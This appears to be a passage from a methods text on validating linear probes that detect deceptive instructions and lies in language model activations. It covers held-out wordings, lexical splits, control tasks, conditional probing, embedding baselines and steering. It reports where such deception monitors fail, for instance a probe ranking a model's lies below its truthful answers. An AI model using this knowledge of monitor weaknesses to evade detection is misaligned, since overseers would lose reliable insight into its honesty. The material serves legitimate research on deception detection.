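Jayabahu tested whether a probe for the instruction depends on its words by writing the honest and deceptive instructions in five ways, training on four and testing on the fifth with new conversations. Four wordings contained an obvious cue, such as truth/falsehood, correct/wrong or disclose/withhold. The other had no such cue, and its two instructions differed only in how they mapped the bit to an answer. The table gives AUROCs for detecting the deceptive instruction in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers.

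| Wording left out of training | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Layer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of the four with a cue | 0.969 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.942 |
| The one without a cue | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.867 |

At layer 8, a researcher with only the four cued wordings would have found near-perfect transfer and concluded that the probe had learned something general. Testing on the cue-free wording shows that the transfer depended on the cue, a residue the other four wordings share. Training on one wording and testing on another gave similar results. At layer 8, probes trained on one cued wording had an average AUROC of 0.948 on the other cued wordings but scored 0.497 on the cue-free one. A probe trained on the cue-free wording scored 0.053 on one of the cued wordings, so it ranked almost every example backwards.

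At layers 24 and 32, no wording scored below 0.974, which supports the view that these probes find something beyond particular words, though the result covers only five wordings, one model and one game. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, transfer to the cue-free wording was also worse on average than transfer among the cued ones at every layer tested. Jayabahu warns against averaging the five results, since only one of the wordings tests whether a probe works without the cue.

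Detecting the instruction is also easier than detecting a lie. Gemma sometimes told the rival the truth despite the deceptive instruction, so Jayabahu could check whether the same probes gave higher scores when the model lied. Only two of the five wordings produced enough examples of both outcomes. At the final layer, the probe tested on one of them had an AUROC of 0.607 for lying. The probe tested on the other had an AUROC of 0.080, so it nearly always gave the truthful answer a higher deception score than the lie. The two probes differed in both their training and test wordings, so the reversal can't be traced to a particular word. Still, a probe can recognise an instruction in wording it has never seen and score the model's lies below its truthful answers.

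## Holding out the swapped words

Held-out words are swapped words that the researcher uses only to test the probe. Memorising "deceptive" does not help a probe classify test sentences that contain "lying" instead.

### Why a random split hides residue

A probe that has learned only the swapped words still scores perfectly on new sentences that contain them, and a random split fills the test set with such sentences. If a researcher writes 100 sentence pairs for each of ten word pairs and randomly moves a fifth of the 1,000 pairs into the test set, about 80 training sentences will contain each swapped word, always with the same label.

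Randomly splitting single sentences, instead of sentence pairs, adds an error that lowers the test score. "The clerk was honest about the sale" may land in the training set and its partner with "deceptive" in the test set. A probe that has memorised the training sentence will then lean towards the wrong label, because both sentences mention the clerk and the sale. The test score combines a gain from memorised words with a loss from memorised sentences, and the size of each is unknown.

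### Classifiers that memorised category words

The remedy comes from research on hypernymy, the relation between a word and the name of its category, such as "dog" and "animal". In the mid-2010s, researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors much like token embeddings. Each classifier received the vectors of two words, either joined end to end or subtracted, and predicted whether the second word named a category of the first.

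Levy and colleagues reported in 2015 that such classifiers mostly learned about one word of the pair and not about the relation between the two. If the training data contain dog/animal, cat/animal and cow/animal, all labelled correct, a classifier can learn that "animal" is a typical category name and accept any pair that ends in it. They called this lexical memorisation and proposed a lexical split, in which the training and test sets share no words.

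In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) added a third vocabulary for tuning, the stage at which researchers choose a classifier's settings. Levy and colleagues had tuned on part of the training data. Shwartz and colleagues noticed that when the tuning and training sets share words, tuning favours the settings that memorise best, and the classifier then does worse on new words. With probes, tuning usually means choosing the layer. A researcher who picks the layer with the best score on trained words may end up with an early layer, where the word itself is easiest to read.

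They compared three methods on a random split and a lexical split. The first was a classifier that used only the embeddings of the two words. The second was a path-based network that used the words linking the two in real sentences, such as "is a" in "parrot is a bird". The third combined both sources. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.746 | 0.637 |
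| Linking words | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| Combined | 0.901 | 0.700 |

Performance fell almost as much for the network that used only linking words as for word embeddings, where the drop looks like a result of memorisation. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan attribute the network's drop to over-general patterns, not memorised words. The lexical split also shrank the training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335, because it excludes any pair with one word in the training set and the other in the test set. A fairer comparison would be between the lexical split and a random split with an equally small training set, and the same control makes sense for probes.

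In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) suspected that small training sets explained the large drops Levy and colleagues found in 2015. Levy and colleagues had discarded about half of their pairs and trained on half of the rest, or about a quarter of the total. Shwartz and colleagues discarded about 30% and trained on nine tenths of the rest. Their classifiers' scores did not fall dramatically on the lexical split.

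They did not conclude that the classifiers had learned the relation. A classifier may instead learn that a region of the embedding space contains typical category names. In one dataset, "device" was in the training data and "appliance" was in the test data, and the two words have similar meanings and vectors. A classifier that had learned to accept "device" would probably accept "appliance" too.

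A further experiment supports this suspicion. They took correct pairs from a standard dataset and swapped in category names from other pairs, which gave 139 wrong pairs such as rifle/animal and salmon/weapon. The best classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision, which is high when the top of its ranking contains few wrong pairs, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The average precision of a measure that used no labelled training pairs rose slightly, from 0.818 to 0.882. The classifier had trained on an ordinary split, so the result doesn't show directly that a classifier can pass a lexical split and fail on swapped pairs, but it makes that outcome likely, because accepting any plausible category name would be enough to pass the lexical split.

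A deception probe can fail in the same way. It may learn the region that contains words for dishonesty and respond to "mendacious", even if that word was not in its training data, regardless of what the sentence claims.

*Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) points to another gap in a test that uses only held-out words. It trained classifiers on the difference between two words' vectors, with no vocabulary shared between training and test, and then added random word pairs to the test data, up to five times its original size. The standard classifier's precision, the share of accepted pairs that were correct, fell rapidly. A classifier trained with extra wrong pairs as negative examples lost little precision. A probe trained only on honesty and deception has likewise had no training on sentences that involve neither, such as "The clerk was late for the sale", so the test set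 should include some.

### The procedure

For one-word pairs, the procedure has six steps.

1. Sort the sentences by word pair, and keep both members of every sentence pair together.
2. Merge word pairs that share a word or a root. Honest/deceptive, honesty/deceit and honest/dishonest belong in one group.
3. Merge groups with similar meanings into clusters. Lying and untruthful might form one cluster, fraudulent and crooked another, and secretive and evasive a third.
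4. Assign whole clusters to training, tuning or testing. Choose the layer, the reading position and any other settings on the tuning clusters only.
5. Rotate the clusters, so that each one serves as test data once.
6. Report a score for every held-out word pair, next to the score for the trained words in new sentences.

Roots matter partly because of the tokenizer. If it splits "dishonest" into "dis" and "honest", the last token of a deception word is the token that stands for honesty elsewhere in the data. A probe trained on honest/deceptive and tested on honest/dishonest could then fail because of this overlap, not because it lacks a representation of deception.

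Researchers can find the groups in step 2 by drawing a graph, with a dot for each word and a line between any two words that form a pair or share a root. Words connected by any chain of lines are in the same group. If every pair on the list contains "honest", the whole list is one group and can't be split into training and held-out words.

In larger datasets the lines often join almost everything, so the researcher has to cut some lines. *RankAlign* (2025), a paper on the gap between the answers language models generate and the answers they judge correct, did this for about 4,000 pairs of words and categories. It used the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, a standard method for dividing a graph in two while cutting few lines, and discarded the pairs whose lines it cut. That left 2,676 pairs for training and 419 for testing.

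*RankAlign* also tried a milder version that held out only category names. The researchers picked ten of the dataset's 44 names by hand for the test set, including "jewelry", "vehicle" and "musical instrument", and checked that these had little overlap in meaning with the 34 left for training. Most lists of words for honesty and deception are short enough to check by eye in the same way, but a researcher who groups the words after seeing the results could choose the split that makes the probe look best.

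Rotating the held-out words makes better use of a short list. In *Instantiation*, Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018) did this for pairs such as Mumbai/city. They divided 5,469 correct pairs, along with incorrect ones for comparison, into 83 test folds. For each fold, they removed every pair from the training and tuning data that contained a word from the fold. Larger folds would have forced them to remove more pairs, so they chose the number of folds that kept the training set at 90% of its original size on average. They decided against holding out one example at a time because it would have taken much more computing. Probes train in seconds on stored activations, so a researcher with a list of ten or twenty clusters can hold out one cluster at a time.

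*HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) includes both a random and a lexical split of its 2,616 word pairs, so that later researchers can report results on both. Few probing datasets come with a standard split like this, and each researcher's choice of held-out words affects the result.

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan object that a lexical split can be too strict, because in ordinary use a classifier has usually seen at least one of the two words before, and knowing how often a word names a category is useful. Likewise, words such as "lied" and "fraud" will often appear in the text a deployed deception probe monitors, so the researcher has good reason to include them in the final training set. Testing on held-out words shows whether the probe has learned anything beyond its word list, but it is a poor guide to how many true and false alarms the probe will raise in use.

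### What the drop measures

Let the margin of a word pair be the amount by which the probe scores its positive sentences above their negative partners, averaged over new sentences. Write q for p + s, the part of the activation difference that all the word pairs share, and ρ for the typical length of the word-specific residue r(k). If the residues are independent and the probe direction is the difference of means over K training word pairs, then

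margin on a trained word pair = |q|² + ρ²/K

margin on a held-out word pair = |q|²

The trained word pair has an extra term because its own residue is part of the probe direction. The two margins together give the cosine similarity of the probe direction with q:

cosine with q = √(held-out margin / trained margin)

With |q| = 1 and ρ = 3, the margins are 10 and 1 with one training pair, and 2 and 1 with nine pairs. These margins give the same cosines as the averaging formula, 0.32 and 0.71, and the researcher can compute them without knowing ρ.

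A good held-out score alone is limited evidence that a probe has little lexical residue. For example, with one training pair, activations with 2,000 entries, and sentence noise of length 10, the positive member of a held-out sentence pair still outscores its partner about 91% of the time, because the residues of unrelated words are almost perpendicular and barely interfere. Yet nine tenths of the direction's squared length is the residue of the one training word pair, and the probe responds ten times as strongly to that pair as to a new one.

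The estimate is too high when the held-out words are related to the training words. If the held-out residue has a cosine of c with the residue in the probe direction, the held-out margin in the one-pair case rises by cρ². With c = 0.5, the margin is 5.5 instead of 1, and the formula gives a cosine of 0.74 when the true value is 0.32. A probe trained on "deceptive" and tested on "deceitful" could therefore appear to have more than twice its true cosine, so step 3 holds out whole clusters.

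The formula gives the cosine with p + s, not with p alone. Held-out words for deception express blame just as the training words do, so a probe that detects blame also passes the held-out test.

### Counting word pairs, not sentences

Sentences that use the same word pair all measure the same r(k), so the unit of evidence is the word pair.

Suppose the true margins vary between word pairs with a standard deviation of τ, and the margins of single sentence pairs vary around their word pair's value with a standard deviation of σ. With K held-out word pairs and n sentences for each, the standard error of the average margin is

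√(τ²/K + σ²/(Kn))

If τ = 1 and σ = 2, four word pairs with 1,000 sentences each give a standard error of 0.50. Twenty word pairs with 25 sentences each give 0.24 and use an eighth as many sentences in total.

A sign-flip test gives a p-value for the K held-out margins, which is the chance of an average at least this large if the probe had learned nothing that carries over to new words. In that case, each margin would be as likely to be negative as positive. The researcher averages the margins, then recomputes the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the original.

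Four held-out word pairs have 16 possible sign combinations. If the margins are 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3, only the observed combination and the one that makes the last margin positive give an average at least as high as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. If all four margins are positive, it is 1/16, or 0.0625. With K word pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2^K, however many sentences there are. Four pairs can't reach the 0.05 threshold, but five can reach 0.031 and ten about 0.001. Related word pairs don't count separately, so K should be the number of clusters of related pairs.

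Rotating the held-out word pair complicates this, because the probes share training data. If two word pairs have average differences d₁ and d₂, a probe trained on either pair has a margin of d₁·d₂ on the other, so the two tests give the same number.

A safer version swaps the labels of whole word pairs before training and repeats the entire rotation for every combination of swaps. Swapping all the labels reverses every probe and leaves every margin unchanged, so the real result always ties with at least one other. With K word pairs, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/2^K, or 0.125 for four pairs and about 0.002 for ten.

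A low p-value doesn't show why a probe transfers, because shared residue also carries over to new words. Scores for individual word pairs are more helpful. If a probe does well on every pair except unfeigned/feigned, where the honest word has the negative prefix, it may be detecting the prefix.

### A worked case from 2023

In 2023, Tigges and colleagues held out words when they looked for a sentiment direction in small language models. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with an adjective and a verb that were both positive or both negative. They fitted the directions at the adjective, using 55 adjectives for fitting and another 30 for testing. They kept the eight verbs, such as "loved" and "despised", for testing.

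The test was an intervention called directional patching, which works like Merin's clamp but with two prompts of opposite sentiment and a single direction. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the patched activation is

a − (a·d)d + (a′·d)d

where a is the original activation and a′ comes from the other prompt. Tigges and colleagues then counted how often the model's preference flipped between positive and negative answers. They also patched one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection with human sentiment labels.

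The table shows the share of answers that flipped in Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Distributed alignment search (DAS) fits a direction by repeatedly patching along it and adjusting it to change the model's answers as much as possible.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
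| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The template results are good evidence that the directions do not depend only on the 55 training adjectives. The random direction had no effect, so the patching itself did not cause the flips.

The evidence has limits, though. All the template percentages are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the test had only 22 cases. If so, the difference of means flipped 18 of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 95%, even if the cases were independent. Tigges and colleagues also report results from the best layer for each direction, apparently without using separate words to choose it, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

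Tigges and colleagues held out individual words rather than clusters of similar words. "Pleasing" is a test word, while "pleasant" and "unpleasant" are training words. The test words "appalling" and "stunning" are similarly close in meaning to the training words "horrific" and "amazing". On the template reviews, they scored the model on ten answers, including "great", "good", "terrible" and "awful", and all ten are also training adjectives.

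The real reviews are a harder test, but they don't hold out the swapped words, since reviewers also write "great" and "terrible". The fall from 81.8% to 17.4% need not come from lexical residue, because a template review carries its sentiment in two words, while a real review may spread it over a whole sentence with concessions and jokes. The DAS direction did much better on real reviews, but its training rewards any direction that changes the model's answers, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit.

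They also tracked the sentiment score of single words through the layers of GPT2-small, using 27 examples of negation such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, the score at the negated word changed sign in 89% of the examples with the difference of means and in 100% with logistic regression. The token embedding of "doubt" is the same with and without "don't", so the change must come from context. The median shift was only 45% for the difference of means, compared with 86% for logistic regression and 107% for DAS.

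### Does the best layer rule out the embedding?

Tigges and colleagues argue that if the sentiment direction were a trivial feature of the token embedding, patching should work best in the first or last layer. On the real reviews, it worked best near the middle. They take this as a sign that the model forms abstract concepts in its middle layers, but call that hypothesis speculative.

The argument counts against a direction made only of the embedding term. It is much weaker against a mixture of embedding and sentiment, because the running vector in the middle layers still contains the embedding, and a direction fitted there can include it.

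Patching might also work best in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to what the direction contains. Patching an early layer changes one direction and leaves the rest of the word's identity in place, so later layers can work out the sentiment of "terrible" again. By the last layers, the model has probably turned the sentiment into a prediction of the next word, and a direction fitted at adjectives may no longer apply. A direction with a large share of lexical residue could therefore show the same peak.

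In their classification results for GPT2-small, a direction fitted by clustering the training adjectives correctly classified 100% of the held-out adjectives and 83.3% of the verbs before the first layer. After one layer, both scores were 100%. A feature of the token embeddings alone therefore passes the held-out-adjective test, so the test can't distinguish a feature of the vocabulary from a representation of what the sentence expresses.

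Adverbs give the layer argument better support. Tigges and colleagues put them in sentences such as "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination", and the same kind of direction started at chance (50%). It rose to 84.2% at layer 6 of GPT2-small and to 94.7% at layer 11 of the larger GPT2-medium. The layers evidently add something that lets the direction generalize from adjectives to adverbs. The tokenizer may explain part of the rise, though. If it splits many adverbs and leaves "ly" as the last token, the embedding at that position is the same for positive and negative adverbs, and any direction would score 50% until attention had moved information about the rest of the word to that position.

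## Comparing the probe with the word's embedding

Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction could classify unseen adjectives before the first layer, so a probe's success on held-out words does not show that the layers have computed anything. An embedding baseline tests whether they have. The researcher builds a classifier or direction from only the token embeddings of the swapped words and checks whether the probe captures anything more.

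### A baseline that can only score 0.5

A common mistake is to put the baseline at the wrong token. The researcher trains one probe per layer at the full stop and uses the layer-0 probe, which comes before any processing, as the embedding baseline. That probe has an AUROC of 0.5 and the layer-12 probe has an AUROC of 1.0, so the researcher concludes that the model computed deception between those layers.

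The layer-0 probe had to score 0.5, because before the first layer the activation at the full stop is the same embedding in every sentence. Every sentence therefore gets the same score, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win. The rise to 1.0 shows only that attention has carried some information about the swapped word to the full stop, which it would also do for warm/cold.

GPT-2's position vectors can instead make the same baseline too high. If "deceptive" takes one more token than "honest" and the sentences are otherwise equally long, the position of the full stop depends on the label. The layer-0 probe then has an AUROC of 1.0 because of sentence length.

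The baseline therefore needs the swapped word's embedding, even when the probe reads a different token. When a word splits into several tokens, averaging their embeddings makes a weak baseline, as Li and Subramani's analogy test suggests. Concatenating the embeddings preserves more information but requires every swapped word to have the same number of tokens.

### Training the same classifier on embeddings

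The first comparison tests whether a linear classifier could do the task from vocabulary alone. The researcher trains the same type of classifier on the swapped words' embeddings, with the same labels and held-out words.

On the trained words, a linear classifier on the word embeddings alone can always match the probe, because the copy ceiling is 1.0. Ten word pairs have only 20 different embeddings, however many sentences contain them, and a linear classifier in thousands of dimensions can separate 20 points under almost any labelling. The comparison is therefore informative only on held-out words.

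Embeddings often have much smaller norms than activations, so the same penalty on large weights restricts the embedding classifier more than the probe. To make the comparison fair, the researcher can rescale both inputs or use the tuning words to choose a separate penalty for each.

The embedding classifier gives a held-out word the same score in every sentence, so each held-out word pair counts as only one test case, and the number of test cases is small. Suppose the classifier ranks eight of ten held-out pairs correctly and the activation probe ranks all ten correctly. The probe's advantage then comes from two pairs, and if the two methods were equally good, both pairs would favour the probe by chance a quarter of the time.

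If the probe and the embedding classifier both do well, the property may be lexical, at least in these sentences. For example, the embedding of "mendacious" may well encode that the word means dishonest. A high score for the embedding classifier doesn't imply a flaw in the model or the probe, but it does mean that the probe's score isn't evidence that the layers computed the sentence's meaning. It also doesn't show that the probe relies on the embedding, because an activation can contain the property both in the embedding and in what the layers have added.

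If the embedding classifier fails and the activation probe succeeds, the layers have made information linearly readable that was not before. That information may still be about the word alone. For example, the layers may only have joined the tokens "dece" and "ptive", or computed the meaning of a rare word. To check, the researcher can run each swapped word through the model by itself and train a classifier on its activation at the same layer. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the rest of the sentence has added nothing to the probe's score.

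### Giving words random labels

A control task measures how much of a probe's success could come from memorising words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built one for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. Their control task gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

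They ran the test on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that process context. The table gives accuracy on the first of those layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points in its ability to memorise. The linear probe was much more selective, but it still learned most of the random tags.

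The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer were more accurate partly because the word itself is easier to identify there.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, and low selectivity as leaving open whether the probe exploited something spurious. Accuracy on one-word pairs can't show that the activations encode the property, because the real labels, like the random ones, depend only on the word. With 20 swapped words, a linear probe learns both sets of labels perfectly, so selectivity is zero whether or not the activations encode deception.

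Margins are more useful than accuracy here. Take K word pairs and flip the labels of each pair at random. As in the held-out test, let q be the part of the activation difference that all the word pairs share, and ρ the typical length of the word-specific residue. For a difference-of-means probe with independent residues, the average margins on trained words are

real labels: |q|² + ρ²/K

random labels: (|q|² + ρ²)/K

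The gap is |q|²(1 − 1/K). With |q| = 1, ρ = 3 and nine word pairs, the margins are 2 and 1.11, and the gap is 0.89. With one word pair, both margins are 10 and the gap is zero, because a single pair can't distinguish a shared direction from a memorised one. The gap equals the margin on held-out words multiplied by 1 − 1/K. The control task can therefore show that the word pairs share something, but not whether that is deception or blame.

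*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks in general, because in them "love" is always a noun or always a verb, unlike in English, and because the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. This objection matters less for one-word pairs, which have the same defect.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that random labels measure only the probe, because the activations may contain information about the control labels even when those labels are random. Its own method, which uses prompts to extract the tags, learned the random tags with 74.48% accuracy, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though another of the paper's experiments indicated the opposite. Uncertainty about what random labels measure matters little for lexical residue, because the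 activations' ability to identify the word is part of what the researcher wants to detect.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorised labels need a longer description than labels that follow a simple rule, even if a probe can learn both. The paper reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

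A control task should randomise whatever shortcut the probe might use, and that shortcut may not be the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) inserts activations from a model's written reasoning into another run and trains probes to predict which insertions succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

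The second control has no equivalent for one-word pairs, because it would shuffle labels among sentences that contain the same word, and those sentences all have the same label.

### Adding the activation to the embedding

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score can mislead when the embedding and the activation encode different information. Suppose a probe has to label words as nouns or verbs, and half of the words are nouns. In every 100 words, 90 can only be one or the other, and the remaining ten are ambiguous and split evenly. A classifier on embeddings gets 95 right, which is all 90 unambiguous words and half of the ambiguous ones. A probe on an activation that encodes the answer only for the ambiguous words gets those ten right and half of the other 90, which makes 55. The activation appears to be 40 points worse than the embedding, although it encodes exactly the information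 the embedding lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by measuring what the activation adds to a probe that already has the embedding. They train one probe on the embedding concatenated with the activation, and another on the embedding concatenated with a vector of zeros. The difference in performance is the activation's contribution. In the example, the joint probe gets all 100 words right and the embedding probe gets 95, so the activation adds five percentage points.

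They measure performance in bits. For a family of probes V, such as linear classifiers, let H(Y | B) be the lowest average log loss with which any probe in V can predict the label Y from the embedding B. With a for the activation, the conditional information is

H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, a)

Restricting the family of probes matters because ordinary mutual information is unchanged by any lossless recoding. If each sentence were given its own serial number, the serial numbers would contain as much information about the label as a model's activations, but a linear probe could do little with the serial numbers.

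Hewitt and colleagues used this to compare ELMo's two layers, a question that control tasks had left unsettled. The table shows the results in bits for each layer, first with the baseline subtracted and then with conditional probing.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
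| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning on the embedding halved the gap between the layers for part of speech. In the twelve-layer RoBERTa model, subtraction made part-of-speech information appear to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the embeddings decayed, while the information added by the layers persisted.

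The results differed for sentiment, the property closest to deception in this study. The labels came from film reviews, and the probes read an average over all the words in a sentence. Conditioning barely changed the results in either model. ELMo's activations still added 0.13 to 0.17 bits beyond the embeddings, out of a maximum of one bit for a yes-or-no label. So the activations held some usable information about sentiment that a linear probe could not get from the average of the embeddings, though vocabulary may still account for most of the sentiment in those reviews.

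On ordinary one-word pairs, conditional probing gives zero bits whatever the activations contain. The embedding of "deceptive" or "honest" already determines the label, so the label's entropy given the embedding, H(Y | B), is zero, and the activations can't add any information. The result would be the same whether they detected deception perfectly or only copied the word.

Holding out words helps only partly. On the training data, the embedding and the activation each separate the classes perfectly, so the joint probe can fit the labels with either one. How it divides its weight between them depends largely on the scale of the two inputs and the penalty on large weights, and these arbitrary factors affect its score on held-out words. Conditional probing works best on data where the same word occurs under both labels, for example when some sentences are negated.

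### Measuring the angle to the embedding

The cosine similarity between the probe direction and the embeddings needs no further training. For K word pairs, the mean embedding difference is

ē = (1/K) Σ [E(w⁺ₖ) − E(w⁻ₖ)]

A researcher compares ē with the probe direction to find out how much of the original word vector the probe has picked up.

The cosine between the probe and the word's embedding needs a baseline, because two unrelated directions are seldom exactly perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for activations with 4,096 entries. At that size, the average absolute cosine is about 0.012, and 95% of cosines fall within 0.031 of zero.

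A cosine of 0.1 is thus about eight times the typical value for random directions, but the embedding direction accounts for only 1% of the probe direction's squared length. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because activations and embeddings both vary much more in some directions than in others. Embedding differences for unrelated word pairs, such as warm/cold or early/late, are a stricter baseline.

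The embedding difference can have a large effect on the probe's score even when its cosine with the probe direction is modest, because the score also depends on how far the activations move along each direction. Suppose the probe direction has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the embedding difference. Swapping the word moves the activation by 10 along the embedding difference and by 1 along the part of the probe direction perpendicular to it. The first movement adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the score gap and the second adds 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so about three quarters of the gap comes from the embedding. This share is worth reporting next to the cosine.

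A probe whose cosine with ē is near zero may still be detecting the word, because the layers also write the word into the activations in other directions. A probe at the full stop receives only copies of the word that attention heads have written in directions different from the original embedding, so it could respond only to the word and still be nearly perpendicular to ē. For such a probe, a low cosine is almost as uninformative as a layer-0 AUROC of 0.5.

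A high cosine doesn't prove that the probe is only a word detector either. Embeddings encode some of what words mean, so a direction that tracks deception may lie close to them, as in the earlier example, where the embedding term and the property were 60 degrees apart.

### Projecting out the embedding differences

Projection asks whether the probe still works without the part of its direction that lies along the embeddings. With one word pair, let ê be the embedding difference scaled to length 1. The projected direction is

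d′ = d − (d·ê)ê

When there are several word pairs, the researcher finds perpendicular unit vectors that span all the embedding differences and subtracts d's component along each to get d′. The researcher then scores the test sentences again with d′. Removing the same directions from the activations and keeping the original d gives identical scores.

Training a new probe on the projected activations instead tests whether any other information in them separates the classes. On the trained words, it almost always will, because the layers have encoded the word again elsewhere.

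AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it can stay the same when a projection shrinks the margin. In the earlier worked example with 200 sentences, projecting out the embedding term cuts the margin by about four fifths, from 4.4 to 0.9. But the sentence noise along the remaining direction is only about 0.1 per pair, so the positive sentence still outscores its partner every time.

If the margin hardly changes, the probe does not depend on the embeddings in their original form, though it may still depend on copies of the word that the layers have made. If the margin collapses, the probe relied on the embedding directions, but the researcher can't tell whether it relied on the word or its meaning. The projection also removes a quarter of the property's squared length when the property lies at 60 degrees to the embedding difference, and 88% when it lies at 20 degrees.

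A narrower version removes only what is specific to each word pair, such as honest/deceptive or sincere/fraudulent. The researcher subtracts the mean ē from each pair's embedding difference and projects out the resulting deviations. This leaves the part the pairs have in common, which includes both their shared meaning and any shared connotation of blame.

Any projection needs its own control. Projecting out ten random directions out of 4,096 removes about 0.24% of a random vector's squared length, so a much larger loss means the embedding directions matter to the probe. Projecting out the embedding differences of ten unrelated word pairs is again the stricter control.

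### Steering with the embedding alone

Researchers can also compare embeddings and activations by their effects on a model's output. In activation addition, they add a direction to the model's activations as it runs and observe how its output changes. If adding an embedding difference changes the output as much as adding an activation difference, the activations may have contributed little beyond the word itself.

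*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* subtracts the activations for a space from those for "weddings", adds the difference to the model at the same layer, and counts completions that mention weddings. In GPT-2-XL, this worked even at the first layer, where the activations are still token embeddings, so an embedding difference can change the topic when added where embeddings normally enter the model. The vector worked best at layer 6, with a success rate above 90%, compared with about 2% without steering. Counting wedding words is a generous measure, since a model that had only received an extra copy of the word would do well on it.

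The vector can also retain words from the prompts. In another example, the paper subtracts "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly", and the model's steered completion repeats "talk about weddings". The extra "do not" shifts every later word by two places, so the shared words don't cancel.

The researchers who developed activation addition also tested embeddings in 2023, with "Anger" and "Calm" instead of "Love" and "Hate". They took the difference of the two words' embeddings, multiplied it by ten and added it at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers. They noticed no more anger in the completions than without steering, whereas adding the difference of the words' activations at layer 20 produced angry completions. This suggests that much of the steering effect comes from what the earlier layers add to the embeddings. But they judged the effect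 by reading completions, and the embedding vector may have been too weak, because embeddings in this model are short compared with activations at layer 20.

They also took the activation difference before layer 2 and added it at layer 20. This made the completions angrier, but less so than the layer-20 vector did, even when they scaled the earlier vector up to a similar length. Length therefore doesn't fully explain why the later vector works better. They did not report results for a scaled-up embedding difference.

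*AutoLexSteer* does match the lengths. It builds steering vectors from prompts that evoke a word without naming it. To steer from "hospital" to "clinic", it uses a positive prompt that asks the model to guess a word from clues such as doctor, patient, outpatient and checkup. The negative prompt replaces outpatient and checkup with emergency and ward. A filter discards lists of clues that contain either answer, a variant of it or a near-synonym. About 130 of every 500 lists pass this and three other filters. The steering vector is the difference between the average last-token activations of the positive and negative prompts.

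The embedding baseline subtracts the embedding of "hospital" from that of "clinic", rescales the result to the length of the steering vector and adds it at the same layer with the same strength. The paper tested both vectors on sentences that Llama-3.1-8B had to complete, for 15 target words. Another language model rated from 0 to 2 how far the completions shifted towards the target word. The paper also measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability.

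| Sentence to complete | Clue vector: score | Embedding difference: score | Clue vector: rise in perplexity | Embedding difference: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already suggests the target word | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| Suggests the source word | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.71 |
| Suggests an unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.42 |

The gap in scores is largest in the first row, but those sentences are the easiest case because the model already gave the target word in at least 60% of trial completions without steering. The second row is the better test of steering, and the clue vector still scores about three times as high there.

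The embedding difference can introduce the wrong sense of a word. In one example, the vector should change "treasury" to "bank" in a sentence that begins "The government moved public reserves to the", but with the embedding difference the model wrote about the bank of a river. The embedding of "bank" covers every sense of the word, while the clues select one.

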